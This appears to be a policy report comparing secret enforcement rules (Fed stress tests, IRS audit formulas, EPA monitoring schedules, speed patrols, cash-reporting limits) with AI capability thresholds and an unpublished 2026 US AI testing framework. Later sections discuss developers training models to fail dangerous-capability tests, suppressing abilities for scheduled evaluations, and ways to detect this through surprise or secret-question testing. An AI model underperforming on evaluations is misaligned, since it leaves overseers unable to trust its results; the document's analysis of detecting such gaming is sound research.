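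The first effect of the new process was a delay. Bloomberg Government's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Federal Reserve adopted scenarios close to its draft but kept every bank's existing buffer until 2027 so that it could first consider the comments on the models. Barr (2026) dissented again in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*. He had warned that the comment process would make the tests stagnate, and he saw the freeze on "outdated" buffers as proof. One transitional year doesn't show that the process will always be slow.

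The banks did very well in June. Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, reported that their total capital fell less in the projection than in any test since the 2020 reform. We can't tell from this whether they gamed the published models, because Barr had already called the proposed 2026 scenario one of the milder ones and the banks may have been in better shape. They also had less to gain than usual from a good result, since their buffers were frozen.

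*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve adopted the final rules in September by six votes to one. Barr voted against them. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍), on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the rules as largely the same as the proposals. From 2028, each bank's buffer will depend on the average of its last two results. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to cut the yearly swings in capital requirements by about half.

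Most of that reduction probably comes from the averaging. If a bank's results are 3, 3 and 5 percent in successive years, its requirement would normally rise by 2 points in the third year. With a two-year average, it would rise by 1 point that year and by another point the next year if the result stayed at 5. The Federal Reserve could have made requirements steadier this way while keeping its models secret, so the banks' complaint about volatility was a weaker reason for publishing the models than their complaints about errors and fairness.

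Nobody yet knows whether banks will game the published models, because the banks have had little time to adjust and the new buffers haven't taken effect. The Federal Reserve gave up secrecy under the threat of a lawsuit, not because an experiment had shown that secrecy was unnecessary. Its 2019 reasons for secrecy may still prove right.

### How AI companies differ from banks

| Question | Bank stress test | AI capability threshold |
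|---|---|---|
| Who sets the trigger? | The regulator | Usually the company |
| Who is tested? | Large banks, using the regulator's models | The company's own AI model, mostly by its own staff |
| Who held or holds the secret? | The regulator kept it from the banks until 2025 | The company keeps it from the public |
| Who can appeal? | The bank, to the regulator | The company has no need to, and outsiders have no formal right to |
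| Is the test repeated? | Yearly for the largest banks and usually every second year for smaller ones | For major new models or periodic reports, often with different tests |

The banks argued that fairness entitled them to know what the law required of them. That argument gives an AI company no reason to disclose a threshold it wrote itself, because the company already knows it. The people who don't know it are those who might be harmed if the company gets its decision wrong. They may well have a claim to know about the risk, but it is a different claim from the banks'. If a government set a secret capability threshold and punished companies for crossing it, the companies could make the banks' argument.

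Such a threshold could also make companies too cautious. A developer that didn't know how much biology help would get its model restricted might block harmless questions from medical researchers. As in the lending example, this would be more likely if the penalty were severe and the government's test often made mistakes. A company's voluntary threshold doesn't cause this kind of caution, because the company set the rule itself and knows what it is, though it may be unsure how capable its model is.

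Banks and AI companies also have different incentives to game their tests. A bank can hold less capital for almost any projected loss it hides, at least until it reaches the 2.5 percent floor. An AI company gains from a lower score mainly when that score puts its model below the threshold. A bank supervisor therefore has to suspect nearly every bank, while outsiders who suspect an AI company of gaming should look most closely at models that score just below the threshold.

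The Federal Reserve used its own models partly because studies had found that banks' models could estimate very different losses for the same loans. It also applied those models to every bank, so one bank's unusual result would stand out. AI companies mostly test their own products with their own methods, which makes it hard to compare OpenAI's conclusions with Anthropic's. A regulator or outside evaluator with enough access could test every company's models the same way.

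AI companies could voluntarily copy the comparison the Federal Reserve makes when it replaces a stress-test model. Under the 2019 policy, staff first run the new model on data and scenarios from earlier years to see how much the results would have changed. If the change would have moved any bank's capital ratio by half a percentage point or more, the Federal Reserve generally phases in the new model over two years. A slow phase-in would be dangerous for AI, where capabilities can change a great deal in months. But when a company retires a test, it could run the old and new versions on the same AI model and publish both results, so readers could see whether a lower score came from the AI model or from the new test.

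## Tax audits, unannounced inspections and public reporting limits

Tax collectors, environmental agencies and police forces also have to deal with people who game their checks. They are more likely to hide whom they will check, or when, than to hide the rule itself, which is rarely secret. In the United States, anyone can look up the tax law, the limits on air pollution and the amount of cash that a bank must report.

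### A public duty and a secret audit formula

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited 0.54 percent of individual returns for tax year 2014. It chooses some returns by scoring them with "discriminant function" (DIF) formulas, which it developed by auditing samples of taxpayers and recording both the reported and corrected figures. According to the federal appeals court ruling in *Long v. United States Internal Revenue Service* (9th Cir. 1987), the formulas identify combinations of entries that tend to go with large corrections. An audit of a high-scoring return will probably find substantial errors.

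Someone who knew the scoring formula could keep underreporting their income and change other entries until their score looked ordinary. They would owe the same tax but be less likely to be audited. Honest taxpayers don't need the formula, because they can work out what they owe from the published law.

Congress protected the formula in 1981, after Susan and Philip Long sued for the survey data under the Freedom of Information Act and won several rulings. Under the Internal Revenue Code's *Confidentiality and disclosure of returns and return information*, 26 U.S.C. 6103(b)(2), no law may force the IRS to disclose its standards for selecting returns, or the data behind them, if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure would "seriously impair" tax collection or enforcement. In an email reproduced in Tax Notes' *Scores Used to Flag Returns for Audit Not Subject to Disclosure* (2019),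 an IRS lawyer applies this rule to the scores of individual returns as well.

The Ninth Circuit ruled in *Long v. IRS* (1984) that courts must decide for themselves whether disclosure would cause the harm the IRS claims. The IRS bears the burden of proof, and the court may inspect the documents in private. The IRS won three years later, when the appeals court accepted a finding that even partial data "could easily allow educated insight" into the formulas. Judge Canby, dissenting in part, would have released the corrected figures alone, reasoning that nobody could reconstruct the formulas without also knowing what the taxpayers had first reported.

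The Longs asked for a panel of experts to design an empirical test of the claimed harm, and the courts refused. So these cases are a good model for supervising a secret, but we can't learn from them how much more people would cheat if the IRS published the formula.

### What the secrecy made hard to see

Secret audit selection can deter cheating, but it can also hide unfairness. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits. The IRS doesn't record race, so they inferred it from names and neighbourhoods. They estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

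Much of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-income workers. In its main programme for auditing them, the IRS looked for overclaimed credits and gave less weight to other unpaid tax. It therefore gave low priority to people who hid so much business income that they appeared to qualify for the credit, and these people were disproportionately not Black. The researchers used results from nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers to simulate a programme targeting all unpaid tax. Under that programme, the IRS would have audited a smaller share of Black taxpayers and found more unpaid tax, though each audit would have cost more.

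The IRS had already disclosed what the programme checked for, but outsiders could not easily find out whom it affected because both the returns and the selection methods were confidential. According to Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2023), this changed after President Biden ordered federal agencies to assess racial equity in their programmes and Treasury economists began working with the researchers. The IRS showed members of the team how it selected returns, on condition that they didn't publish details that would help people avoid an audit.

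Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), has also examined IRS information that the public can't see. *IRS Return Selection* found unclear objectives and inconsistent records in the division that audits small businesses and the self-employed. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GAO staff saw the IRS's internal list of 126 AI uses. The IRS could leave 65 of these off its public list because they were sensitive or exempt research. GAO also found that the internal list omitted several AI tools bought to help build criminal cases. An overseer with access to confidential records can still miss what the agency hasn't recorded.

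### A calendar that polluters could read

American air monitoring shows what can happen when people know the date of a check. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits the concentration of small particles in the air. If a county exceeds the limit, its factories face stricter permits and it can lose federal highway money. Because staff had to collect and analyse filters by hand, the EPA let many sites take measurements only every sixth day, and it published the coming year's dates on its website.

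Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to measure pollution on the other five days. The satellite passed over at about 10:30 each morning and recorded how much sunlight particles in the air blocked. In the areas around 1,193 monitoring sites, particulate pollution from 2001 to 2013 was 1.6 percent lower on monitored days than on unmonitored ones. Pollution did not differ significantly among the unmonitored days.

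Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so the monitoring calendar is the likely cause of the gap. Zou found no gap around sites that took measurements every day, or around more than 800 monitors for other hazardous pollutants, most of which followed the same calendar but weren't used to enforce a legal limit. When the EPA's six-day sites closed, the gap around them disappeared because pollution rose on what had been the monitored days.

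The gap was much larger than average, at more than 7 percent, when a county's reading for the previous month had been above 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the limit for the annual average. There was no detectable gap when recent readings had been far below the limit. People seem to have cut pollution on monitored days mainly when their county was in danger of breaking the limit.

A gap of 7 percent could change the verdict on a county. Suppose its true average is 15.8, but pollution on monitored days is always 7 percent lower than on other days. The monitor would record an average of about 14.9, and the county would pass. (Real gaps were not this large all year, so this is an extreme case.)

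Zou suspected that local governments had coordinated some of the reductions, because they faced the penalties and saw the readings. Local governments were about 10 percent more likely to start a public air quality warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy, on a monitored day. The monitoring schedule seems to have affected about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data. Zou had no direct evidence about factories' decisions, but large gaps in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days were more common in places with many wood product manufacturers, which usually have spare capacity and can move production to another day.

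A random calendar can't be kept secret from field staff, because they need to know when to collect the filters, and many of them work for the local governments that want good readings. Even a secret calendar couldn't stop the person who runs a monitor from turning it off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 monitors for signs that local governments were switching them off strategically. They found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of monitors that fitted the pattern.

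More frequent checks worked better. Around sites that measured every third day, the gap was below 0.3 percent and could have been due to chance. However, Zou found some signs of gaming at sites far from any daily monitor. The EPA estimated in 1993 that a site cost about $21,000 a year on the six-day schedule and $41,000 with daily measurement.

### When hidden patrols work

An authority that can't check everything has to decide whether to announce its checks. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) argued that the best choice depends on how expensive compliance and monitoring are.

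Suppose ten police patrols each cover one mile of a 100-mile road. A driver gains 30 from each mile of speeding, and a patrol fines anyone it catches 200. If the patrols are hidden at random, the chance of meeting one on any given mile is 10%, so the driver expects to lose 0.1 × 200 = 20 by speeding on that mile. This is less than 30, so the driver speeds everywhere. If the police announce where the patrols are, the driver slows down on those ten miles and speeds on the other 90.

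With a fine of 400, the expected loss from hidden patrols rises to 40 on every mile, so nobody speeds. Any fine above 300 would have the same effect. Announced patrols would still protect only ten miles.

The police can also announce part of the plan. If the fine is 200, they could say that all ten patrols will be somewhere on a particular 66-mile stretch. The chance of meeting one there is 10 in 66, so the expected loss from speeding is 30.3, just enough to deter it.

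| Fine | What the police announce | Miles without speeding |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Nothing about location | 0 |
| 200 | A 66-mile stretch | 66 |
| 200 | The exact miles | 10 |
| 400 | Nothing about location | 100 |
| 400 | The exact miles | 10 |

*A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that police who want to minimise crime may likewise do best to concentrate enforcement in occasional periods of especially heavy surveillance.

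Lazear applied the same reasoning to exams. A student who finds learning very hard may give up if anything could be on the test, so it is better to announce exactly what it will cover so that the student learns at least that much. A more able student will learn more from a less predictable test.

The speed limit is public in every version of the example. Drivers also need to know the size of the fine and roughly how many patrols there are, because hidden patrols deter speeding only if drivers suspect they exist. The model therefore supports hiding where the police are but telling drivers nearly everything else.

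Secret checks on AI companies would probably deter little if the penalties were small. Suppose an inspector secretly chooses one in ten of a company's safety commitments to examine, and the company is fined $1 million for each breach found, the most California can fine it per violation. The expected fine for a breach is $100,000, so a company that would save $500,000 by breaking a commitment would break it unless it feared some other loss, such as damage to its reputation. The inspector might achieve more by naming the most dangerous capabilities in advance and examining every commitment that concerns them, while keeping the test questions secret.

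### Staying below 10,000 dollars

American banks must report to the Treasury any cash transaction of more than $10,000. The limit has to be public because bank staff across the country apply it. Customers who want to hide cash from the government can therefore keep each deposit just below the limit.

Congress kept the reporting threshold public and created a separate offence, usually called structuring, of splitting up cash transactions to avoid a report, even if the customer earned the money honestly. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 every evening because that is the day's takings commits no offence, but one who divides $27,000 into three deposits to avoid the report does. Prosecutors have to prove that the customer intended to avoid the report, which is harder than adding up the deposits.

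Banks must also report suspicious transactions and must not tell the customer about the report. Someone who deposits $9,500 several days in a row may avoid the automatic report but prompt a suspicious activity report. The exact limit is easy to apply, and the bank's judgement covers some suspicious deposits below it.

In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court overturned a structuring conviction because the prosecution had not proved that the defendant knew structuring was illegal. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and learned that it would have to report a large cash payment, so he went to several banks and bought cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. Later that year, Congress removed the need to prove that a defendant knew structuring was illegal. Since then, a person who knows about the reporting duty and deliberately avoids it can be guilty without that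 knowledge.

A public limit can also go out of date, but governments can change it, even for one region, without making it secret. The $10,000 limit dates from the early 1970s and has never risen with inflation. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), members of Congress wrote in a letter that banks filed about 21.5 million of these reports in 2025, and cited a GAO finding that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4 percent of such reports. *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026) reported in July that the limit was still $10,000. The *STREAMLINE Act*, a bill in Congress, would raise it to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation. The Treasury temporarily lowered the limit to $1,000 for some money services businesses near the Mexican border, according to the compliance site PolicyRisk.

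A similar offence for AI would cover developers that arrange their training or testing to avoid a capability threshold. It would apply to a company that trained a model to fail a virology test while keeping related skills intact, but not to one whose model scored low because the company had taught it little biology. Internal messages might show why a model scored low, so the rule would work best if companies had to record why they changed a test or a training run.

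### Rules for the public and rules for officials

In *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (1984), the legal philosopher Meir Dan-Cohen gave a general account of when the law may hide something. He distinguished conduct rules, which set out how the public should behave, from decision rules, which set out how officials should deal with people's behaviour. He imagined a world of "acoustic separation", in which the public and officials live in separate soundproof rooms and each group hears only the rules meant for it.

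One of Dan-Cohen's examples is duress, the defence that someone committed a crime because of a threat. If everyone knows that the law excuses people who give in to threats, some may give in too easily. With acoustic separation, the public would hear only that the act is a crime and would resist for as long as possible, while judges could still excuse those who couldn't resist. People can find out what judges do, so the separation is never complete, but he thought that parts of criminal law worked this way.

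The tax system fits the distinction well, since the tax code is a conduct rule and the audit formula is an instruction to officials. This example is also easier to defend than the duress one, because the formula only determines whom the IRS examines. The IRS must still judge those taxpayers by the published law.

Lon Fuller had set out the main objection to secret rules twenty years earlier, in *The Morality of Law* (1964). He imagined a king, Rex, who decides his subjects' disputes by a code he keeps secret. The subjects object because they can't plan their lives around rules they don't know. Fuller thought that a system counted as law only if officials published its rules and acted in line with them. Immanuel Kant had gone further in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), arguing that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle is incompatible with being made public.

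A secret audit formula passes Fuller's test fairly easily because taxpayers can still know everything they must do, whereas a secret tax rate would fail it. Kant's test is harder to apply to the formula, but the IRS can announce that it hides its selection method and explain why, and the policy still works. The policy that Elzayn and colleagues uncovered fits Kant's test less comfortably, because the agency might have found it hard to defend its priorities in public if people had known how unequal the results were.

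Hidden leniency is more troubling than hidden severity in AI thresholds. If a company publishes a strict-sounding threshold but privately tells its testers to be lenient, the company benefits and the public bears the risk. In criminal law, hidden severity is more troubling, because hidden leniency harms nobody who obeyed the published rule.

Acoustic separation also requires two groups, one that follows the rules and one that applies them. An AI company that judges its own models belongs to both, so hiding the decision rule from everyone else doesn't create that separation.

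### Which parts of an AI threshold could be secret

None of the examples gives a good reason to hide the wording of a capability threshold, the score that counts as crossing it or the promised response, which are like the speed limit and the fine. There is a good case for hiding a test's date and choice of questions from the company, since these are like the position of the patrols.

OpenAI's "indicative thresholds" are harder to classify. Like DIF scores, they only help decide what to investigate further, so the tax example supports secrecy for them more than for any other part of an AI framework. But OpenAI, unlike a taxpayer, sets them itself. An outside evaluator could reasonably keep its own screening score secret from the companies if a court or an auditor could inspect it, as judges and GAO can inspect the IRS's methods.

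An AI evaluator also has far fewer subjects than a tax agency. The IRS needs a selection formula because it receives well over 100 million returns a year. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so an evaluator could examine all of them and would not need to hide which it had chosen. Frequent testing would also give companies less time to behave differently between tests, as with the air monitors. The evaluator would still have to choose a sample of tests, since nobody can test every dangerous skill in every setting.

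Tax and traffic authorities can also tolerate missing many violations, because a fine can make up for some of the damage and deter future offenders. A fine cannot undo a pandemic that an AI model helped to cause. Unannounced checks on AI models would therefore have to happen both before and after release, and catch most of the dangerous cases instead of relying on deterrence.

An evaluator could use Zou's method to find out whether companies are gaming scheduled tests. It would test a model on an agreed date, then test the version in use without warning, with equally difficult questions and the same effort to elicit its abilities. Consistently higher scores on the surprise tests would suggest that the company had suppressed the model's abilities for the scheduled ones. The evaluator would need access to the model without its safety filters, because the filters on an ordinary customer's account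 could hide some of the model's abilities. To keep the tests a surprise, the company would have to grant that access permanently rather than on request.

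## The unpublished United States framework for testing AI models

In June 2026 the United States government decided to measure AI models against a classified capability threshold. It then wrote rules for participating companies and showed them to some of those companies, but refused to publish them. Most of what the public knows about the rules comes from unnamed sources and a list of withheld documents.

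### What the order keeps secret

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June. It gave several agencies 60 days to create a benchmark and a framework.

The "classified benchmarking process" measures how well AI models can hack and sets the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

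The framework is voluntary. A developer can use it to find out whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and choose with officials which "trusted partners" will get the model early. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to those partners. The general public may get the model later still, although news reports often describe the period as 30 days before release. A draft from May had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

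The executive order classifies only the benchmark. The law firm analysis *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (Cooley, 2026) contrasts this classified benchmark with the European Union's public criteria. The order does not classify the framework, but it doesn't require anyone to publish it either. It requires confidentiality for the models companies hand over, which protects the companies' property and not the government's rules.

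Crossing the threshold has few formal consequences. The order doesn't call for safeguards or a pause, and it rules out any mandatory licence. It creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so a developer could not rely on it to challenge the NSA's decision. The threshold also covers only hacking, so a model could be dangerously good at biology and still not be covered.

### Restrictions before the framework existed

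The government intervened without waiting for the framework. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which took them off the market. On 26 June OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI as saying it was limiting the release at the government's request and had told officials who the partners were. The government approved a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model the next day.

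Officials also cut back what the public learned from government tests. The Commerce Department's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used to share information about models' capabilities with the public. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that a June directive curbed the unit. *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), from the small news site The Standing, reports that officials told the unit to stop publishing its assessments until agencies had implemented the order.

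### The August briefing and the lawsuit

On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been complete by the deadline. The official added that even if things are unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The White House had not disclosed the document, its testing metrics or a start date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026).

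The next day, officials went over the framework with companies at the White House. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended, according to Forlini's sources in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. By mid-September it had received 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that almost all of the text was redacted and that the pages revealed little except that two senior technology officials had taken part in the discussions.

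Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, the trusted partners, the legal authority, and the terms for joining a related clearinghouse for software flaws. Although the two sides had struck an agreement in September, the government declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. Its letter of 30 October withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list that came with the letter:

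- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated 31 July.
- The only record offered on legal authority is a seven-page draft of an executive order, dated 24 May.
- The other 28 records, dated 25 June to 17 September, are emails and one letter telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a covered model before its release.

As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the government may withhold them.

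The emails show that officials were already clearing companies' customers on 25 June, five weeks before the framework was finished and a day before OpenAI's limited launch. They were still doing so in September.

The remaining details come mostly from people who spoke to reporters anonymously, above all in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026).

| Question | Official documents | Unnamed sources |
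|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered? | Those that reach a classified threshold for hacking ability | Closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, with neither term clearly defined |
| Who decides? | The NSA's director, after consulting others | Officials from several agencies carry out the review |
| What happens during the review? | The government has access for up to 30 days | Staff have limited access to the model, which is stored securely, with detailed logs |
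| What about open models? | The order does not mention them | The framework excludes them |
| Who gets early access? | Partners chosen by the developer and officials, names withheld | It is unclear whether foreign governments qualify |

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), by a second group of reporters, also reports the exclusion of open models, so that detail is better supported than most. Nobody outside the process can check the other details against the unpublished text.

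### The case for secrecy

The White House declined to explain its decision when Axios asked, according to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The October letter gave legal grounds, including that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". The government also relied on a 2015 law about sharing cybersecurity information, on the confidentiality of companies' customer lists, and on privileges for legal advice, presidential communications and internal deliberation.

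These grounds don't explain what an enemy would do with the documents, but there is a good argument for keeping the benchmark secret. A foreign developer with the NSA's tests would learn which hacking skills the agency fears most and could train a model on them. Some tests may use software flaws that nobody has fixed yet, as happened when OpenAI tested Astra, or may reveal how the NSA breaks into computers. Publishing the names of trusted partners could also be dangerous, because spies would learn where to look for an early copy of a powerful model.

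Security gives little reason to hide the length of a review, the rules for logging access or the definition of a covered model. OpenAI publishes its definition of critical hacking ability, which seems unlikely to help an attacker. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, who criticizes the framework in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (2026), accepts that officials should hide details that would help someone carry out a cyberattack, but sees no justification for also hiding definitions and criteria.

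The official's remark in August is also awkward for the government, because it suggested that at least part of the framework was unclassified and that the White House preferred not to share it. In October the government asserted that it could not separate out any releasable passage from the 60 pages. Officials may have good reasons that they can't disclose, and a judge could test this by reading the seven pages in private, as judges can with tax audit formulas.

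### Whether the secrecy prevents gaming

Unlike a company that writes its own threshold, the NSA can keep its benchmark secret from the developers whose models it tests, so they can't suppress only the hacking skills the benchmark measures. Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, which makes it harder to get a good result by submitting a weaker early version.

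How well the unpublished framework works depends on how much of it developers have seen. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models are tested under it, commented jointly on a draft. According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), which cites Politico, they asked the White House to let developers keep running A/B tests (comparing versions of a model) during development without government interference, and the White House agreed.

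A company that has read the framework has not necessarily seen the benchmark, and no report describes companies seeing the test questions. If "state of the art" has no clear definition, reading the framework wouldn't help a company keep a model just below the threshold. But the order lets officials share assessments with developers, and a developer can learn something about the threshold from each decision. Suppose a company's own hacking test gives three of its models scores of 40, 55 and 62, and the NSA decides that only the last is covered. If the two tests measure roughly the same thing, the company now knows that the threshold lies between 55 and 62 on its own scale. A company submitting its first model has no earlier decisions to learn from. Large developers submit the most models, so they can narrow down the threshold fastest unless the NSA keeps changing its tests.

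Gaming the test may not be the main danger. Hacking draws on programming skill, so a company that games the test might damage a product it sells, as with Magic's trigger. Some companies may even want the government to cover their models, if customers treat the review as an endorsement.

Under the reported exemption for open models, a developer could also avoid review by publishing its model's weights for anyone to download, which could not be undone. Companies that earn their money from closed models have a strong commercial reason not to do this, but others could release very capable models without any review. Keeping the exemption from the public would not stop a developer that had read the framework from using it.

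Compared with the leading companies' safety frameworks, the government's threshold is secret at almost every layer:

| Layer | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | United States government |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Public | General subject public, definition withheld |
| Test | Described in general terms | Classified |
| Cut-off | Not public, or not set in advance | Classified |
| Results | Public, with redactions | Shared with developers "as appropriate" |
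| Response | Public | Outline public, detailed terms withheld |

The Federal Reserve's 2019 rule was to share information about its stress test with banks only if it also shared that information with the public. The White House, by contrast, has shown its framework to companies it may test but withheld it from people who could check how officials apply it.

### Companies that have read the rules and companies that have not

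Reports differ on who saw the framework. Forlini's sources said smaller companies were at the August meeting. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) relays reporting that officials generally left out smaller and open-source developers. These accounts are compatible if a few small companies came to the White House but most were not invited.

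Knowing the rules would help a company even if officials treated everyone fairly. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its next model will be covered. Preparing secure storage and access logs in advance costs $2 million, and being caught unprepared costs $10 million in delays. Without preparation it expects to lose 0.3 × 10 = $3 million, so it prepares and always spends $2 million. A rival that can tell from the rules whether its model is covered spends the $2 million only when necessary, or $0.6 million on average. The difference is $1.4 million a model. (All the numbers are invented.)

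The order partly remedies this by letting a developer ask the government whether a particular model is covered. The developer still wouldn't learn the rule, or whether a competitor with a similar model had received the same answer. This disadvantage matters most for developers just behind the leaders, since many companies with less advanced systems will probably never come near the threshold.

Leaving out open models could help or hurt their developers. The developers avoid a review, which is useful if they are trying to catch up. But Nolan reports a worry that customers will prefer closed models the government has approved, and some companies that work with open models don't know whether they could submit one. The framework would also not cover the Chinese open models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot that most worry officials in Washington.

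### Favouritism and the unpublished licence

Without the criteria, outsiders can't tell a justified decision from a political one. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, gives two hypothetical examples. In one, officials name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democrats. In the other, they hold back one company's model while approving a model from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. The institute grants that the June action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

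Critics have some reason for suspicion, because the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over its contracts with the military. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June decision arbitrary. The decision had apparently followed a report from Amazon about a way around the model's safeguards, not a formal test or an agreed threshold. According to the article, it was hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. If the government had already published a threshold, readers could at least have compared the model with it. Secrecy also hurts officials who act properly, since they can't easily show that they did. None of these critics presents evidence that officials have used the framework itself to favour anyone.

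The complaint about licensing is better supported. Critics with very different politics make it, including the Center for American Progress, Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute and the Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026). Anthropic lost access to its market in June, and two weeks later OpenAI agreed to a "voluntary" request. A company that has seen a rival lose market access may not feel free to refuse such a request.

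The government can answer that the order explicitly rules out licences. In a statement quoted by PBS, the White House also said that it was not overseeing all new models. Export controls come from a separate legal power, and officials used them before the framework existed. So the events of June and July are good evidence that the government decided when certain models could reach the public, but they don't show what happens to a company that declines to take part now. If refusing carries a penalty, the framework works like a licence whose conditions the public can't read. A licensing law would usually state those conditions and let an applicant appeal.

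### Proposals to publish part of it

In September more than two dozen groups from the left and right wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework. They wanted it to share "the parameters of the process", according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, which helped organise the letter, pointed out that Congress was deciding how to regulate AI without being able to read the administration's rules.

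Londoño proposes publishing the definitions of "covered model" and "state of the art" and the evaluation criteria, and restricting only the details useful to attackers. This would address most of smaller developers' objections. It might not reduce favouritism much, because officials could apply vague public criteria unevenly, and the results would remain secret.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) would keep the benchmark classified but change who checks it. It objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside would catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and experience with the agencies involved, and they don't depend on money from AI developers.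 Government officials would still make the final decision. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would also publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

The research centres would probably be good at finding technical errors, but they would offer less protection against political pressure because the government pays them. Published criteria for trusted partners would offer more, because an excluded hospital network or power company could see that it qualified and complain. The government could publish the criteria without naming the partners, so this part of the proposal would pose little security risk.

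The Center for American Progress wants Congress to go further and give the executive a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and a right to go to court. Disclosure would make the largest difference where outsiders now see nothing. For example, after each covered model's release, officials could publish the dates its review began and ended, without the NSA revealing any test questions. If one company regularly waited 30 days and a competitor with similar models waited five, people would know to ask why.

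## Arrangements between full publication and secrecy

Critics of the White House framework mostly want officials to publish the criteria and keep only the dangerous details secret. AI companies could do the same with their own thresholds. They could also show the secret part to a few outsiders, publish it after a delay, or publish a code that lets people check later that the secret part hasn't changed.

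### Secret questions held by an outside evaluator

A company could publish a threshold's wording, cut-off and promised response, and leave the test to an outside evaluator. The evaluator would announce how many questions the test has and which subjects they cover, but keep the questions secret, even from the company.

Keeping test questions private makes the test harder to game. It also keeps the questions out of training data and away from people who want to build a weapon. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues wrote about 1,200 problems to match a popular public test and kept them private. Several families of models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, probably because they had partly learned the public ones. The leading models did about equally well on both.

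An evaluator could use the same comparison to look for gaming. Suppose a biology test has 100 public questions and 100 secret ones of equal difficulty. A model that has memorised the public questions will do better on the public half, while a model trained to fail them will do worse. If the model's true score is about 50 percent, chance alone will produce a gap of more than 14 points about one time in twenty, so a score of 30 percent on the public half and 55 percent on the secret half would need an explanation.

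This arrangement fails if the company gets the questions, which can happen before any testing. In January 2025 Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's test of advanced mathematics, and could see most of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. Nobody has shown that it trained on them, but many people who read about its high score didn't know it had this access.

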